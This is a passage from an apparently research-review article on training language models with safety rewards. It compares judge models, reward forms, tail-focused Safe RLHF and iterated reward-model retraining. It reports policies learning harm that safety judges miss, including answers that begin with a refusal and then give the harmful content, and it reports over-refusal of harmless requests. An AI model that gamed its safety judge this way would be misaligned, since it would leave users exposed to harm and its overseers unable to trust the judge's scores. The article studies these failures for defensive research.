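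A stricter threshold of 99% reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed a stronger judge. A newer version of Jev hardly helped, with 29 confident misses on the same test.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues then trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a pool of 12,000 prompts. The pool was 40% harmful requests, 30% requests that only sound alarming, and 30% general instructions. At each of 300 steps, each policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and training favoured the responses that scored above the average for their prompt.

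Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, judged the responses but played no part in the reward. They let the researchers estimate both the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passed and its amount, measured as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts. These can move in opposite directions, as they did in the first of the two main Llama runs. The table converts Qwen3Guard's figures for that run to counts:

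| Per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 |
| Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed | 148 | 54 |
| Passed responses as a share of the harmful ones | 14% | 18% |

The share of harm that Jev missed rose because the harm it could detect fell faster. The amount of missed harm still fell by almost two thirds. A developer who tracked only the share would overlook this drop and conclude that the policy was learning to evade the judge.

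The amount fell by Qwen3Guard's count in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. It fell by gpt-oss's count in ten. The share rose in most runs. Training therefore greatly reduced average harm, but the harm that remained was harder for the judge to detect. The offline tests suggest that other judges would miss much of it too.

### How the form of the reward changed the result

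In another pair of Llama runs, Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but gave each response a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Missed harm then increased in both runs. The table compares both runs for this reward with those for the other rewards. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, of which the researchers used 300. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

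| Reward used to train Llama | HarmBench attack success | Confidently missed harm, early to late | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | – | 28.7% | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 1.5% to 0.5%, 1.7% to 1.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 1.3% to 0.5%, 1.4% to 0.5% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
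| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 2.4% to 3.9%, 2.0% to 3.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.3% to 0.2%, 0.2% to 0.2% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

The third column uses Qwen3Guard's count. The last column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained policy's answers when the prompts were ordinary instructions. A rate of 50% would mean no change.

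With the yes/no reward, HarmBench attack success fell by more than 40%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted the reward, even though confidently missed harm rose by more than 60%.

Lee and colleagues point out that a yes/no reward gives the policy much less to learn from. If all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average and the policy learns nothing. This happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the yes/no reward and for 70% to 75% when the probability was the reward. But the experiment doesn't establish that sparse rewards caused the rise in missed harm. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the yes/no verdicts instead of Jev, the increases on Llama were not statistically significant, and on Qwen missed harm fell slightly.

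The increase under Jev's yes/no reward was largest on medical prompts (5.2 percentage points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 percentage points). Lee and colleagues looked at these prompts separately only after seeing the results, and with gpt-oss the change on them was not significant, so this result is preliminary and needs further study.

By gpt-oss's count, missed harm increased in both WildGuard runs, significantly in the first (from 0.95% to 2.01%), although both looked excellent by Qwen3Guard's count. Most of the responses behind that increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe. A policy can learn this pattern from any reward that gives too much weight to how an answer begins, and a second judge with the same weakness won't detect it.

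The largest safety gain came from a reward that also scored how useful the policy's answers were on ordinary prompts. This reward cut the attack success rate on Llama from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. When the reward was Jev's probability alone, one of the two runs still had an attack success rate of 15.3%, and the policy's answers to ordinary instructions became shorter and worse. On Qwen, the same combined reward lowered the rate from 24.0% to 2.7% in one run and 11.7% in the other, but the policy's answers still lost to the starting model's more often than they won.

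The final figures also depend on when training stops. The Llama run that ended at 15.3% had been at 3.3% after 100 steps and 1.3% after 200. With only two runs per reward, differences of a few points between rewards mean little. Over-refusal varied just as widely. Qwen refused 17.9% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests before training, then 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other after training on Jev's probability alone.

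### What people found in the missed responses

All these counts of missed harm rely on other models' judgments, so Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only eight of these 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The figure was 11.1% for responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe rather than controversial, but there were only 18 of those. The automated counts therefore overstate missed harm in these runs, by a factor of seven to nine according to Lee and colleagues.

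Across the whole sample, people labelled ten confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in some runs, caught none of them. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one, the same one for both. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that even the best judges share Jev's blind spot.

The evidence for that is thin, because people disagreed about the same responses. The annotators' agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never both labelled a confidently passed response harmful. When a frontier model called one of the ten harmless, it disagreed with only one annotator. Some of the shared blind spot may be borderline responses with no clear right answer. That explanation works less well for the 30 misses in WildGuardTest, which came from a separate set of human labels.

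The audit also can't show whether missed harm rose or fell, because it covered only the end of training. It did not include the yes/no or WildGuard runs, where the automated judges had found increases.

A stronger judge helped with responses Jev was uncertain about. GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. But GPT-4o-mini also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 25.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts during training for responses Jev was uncertain about, Llama refused more harmless requests in both runs, with no clear gain in safety.

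### Constraining the worst responses

A policy can score well on average while a few of its responses do great harm. Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022 that stronger penalties for bad behaviour might improve a policy's worst outputs. Safe RLHF, a later method, trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a cost model on harm labels, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. But 99 responses with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100 have the same average as 100 responses with a cost of 1 each.

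Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a condition on the whole range of costs. They sort the costs of the policy's responses from lowest to highest, do the same for the model it started from, and compare the two lists position by position:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\right)dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

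Here $Q_{\pi}(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of the policy's responses fall, and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the starting model. The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each value of $q$ counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, which Chittepu and colleagues set at 10. The weights can be equal, or they can all be placed on the highest values of $q$ so that only the most harmful responses count.

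The condition counts only the positions where the new policy is less harmful, so with equal weights it can miss an increase in harm among the worst responses. Suppose every response from the starting model has a harm score of 0, while 90% of the new policy's responses score −20 and 10% score 50. The integral is 18, so the policy meets the condition even though its worst tenth is much more harmful. If all the weight falls on the worst tenth, the integral is 0 and the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee the full improvement only when the new policy isn't more harmful at any position that carries weight.

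In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven ways of weighting responses, three times each, using reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. On test prompts from the same dataset, 55% of the starting model's responses were safe, compared with 93% for ordinary Safe RLHF and 97% for the version that weighted only the worst responses. But the cost model used in training also scored these test responses, so any harm it failed to recognise would count as safe in both.

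The results on HarmBench are more informative because neither the policies nor the cost model had trained on its prompts, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful. All seven versions clearly beat the starting model. Against Safe RLHF, the version that gave increasing weight to worse responses had the clearest result, winning 30.4% of the comparisons, losing 20.7% and tying the rest. The version that weighted only the worst responses won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Two versions, including the one with equal weights, lost slightly more often than they won.

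These comparisons count how often a response was less harmful, not by how much, so they don't directly test whether the worst responses improved. A better test would compare the most harmful few per cent of each policy's responses, as rated by people or by several independent judges.

Emphasising the tail also works only if the cost model puts the right responses there. A harmful response that the cost model mistakes for a safe one gets a low cost, so putting extra weight on high costs doesn't help. The cost model can also raise false alarms. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the original Safe RLHF cost model heavily penalises harmless answers containing words such as "lock picking" or "dangerous". In the paper's two examples, safe responses got costs of 0.80 and 0.70, both of which count as unsafe. A constraint on the tail would push the policy hardest away from such answers. Two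 examples published alongside a competing cost model don't show how common the problem is, but it resembles the false alarms about minority groups that other researchers found in ordinary reward models.

### Combining reward models and collecting new labels

A developer can also try to correct the reward itself, either by combining several reward models or by retraining with labels on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested both over four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a large "gold" reward model labelled the responses in place of humans, and a new small reward model learned from those labels. Because the gold model could score every response, the researchers could see when the policy's reward rose without any real improvement.

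After one round of training, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distance when each round restarted from the original policy. Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds worked best, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained no matter how the researchers combined the data, reward models and policies.

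Restarting from the original policy was also the safest choice. A policy that continued from the previous round's weights couldn't recover after over-optimising in the second round, even with a better reward model. If the same holds for harmful content, a developer who finds that a policy has learned to exploit a safety reward should correct the reward and retrain from the original policy.

Combining reward models helped less. When the reward models had 70 million weights, averaging the scores of all the models so far was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million weights, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

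Wolf and colleagues used general instructions, small models and simulated labels, so their results may not apply to judgments of harm. The overlap between judges' errors in the Jev study gives a rough idea of what an ensemble could achieve on such judgments. If a developer accepted only responses that both Jev and Llama-Guard-3 passed with confidence, half of Jev's 30 misses would still get through, compared with about three if the judges' errors were independent. Reward models trained on the same harmlessness data would probably share even more of their mistakes.

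Bai and colleagues found that retraining Anthropic's assistants weekly in 2022 significantly improved them and supplied the high-scoring responses that the earlier data lacked. But this result provides little evidence about harm, because the new labels were all for helpfulness and did not cover the harmful responses that the policies could still produce.

Collecting such examples becomes harder as the policy improves. By the later steps of the first main Llama run in the Jev study, only about 54 in 10,000 responses to harmful prompts were confident misses, even by Qwen3Guard's generous count, so labelling 1,000 responses at random would find about five. Labelling the responses on which two judges disagree is far more efficient, and it found eight harmful responses among 60 in the human audit. People also found two harmful responses that both judges had passed, which a search for disagreements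 would never have selected.
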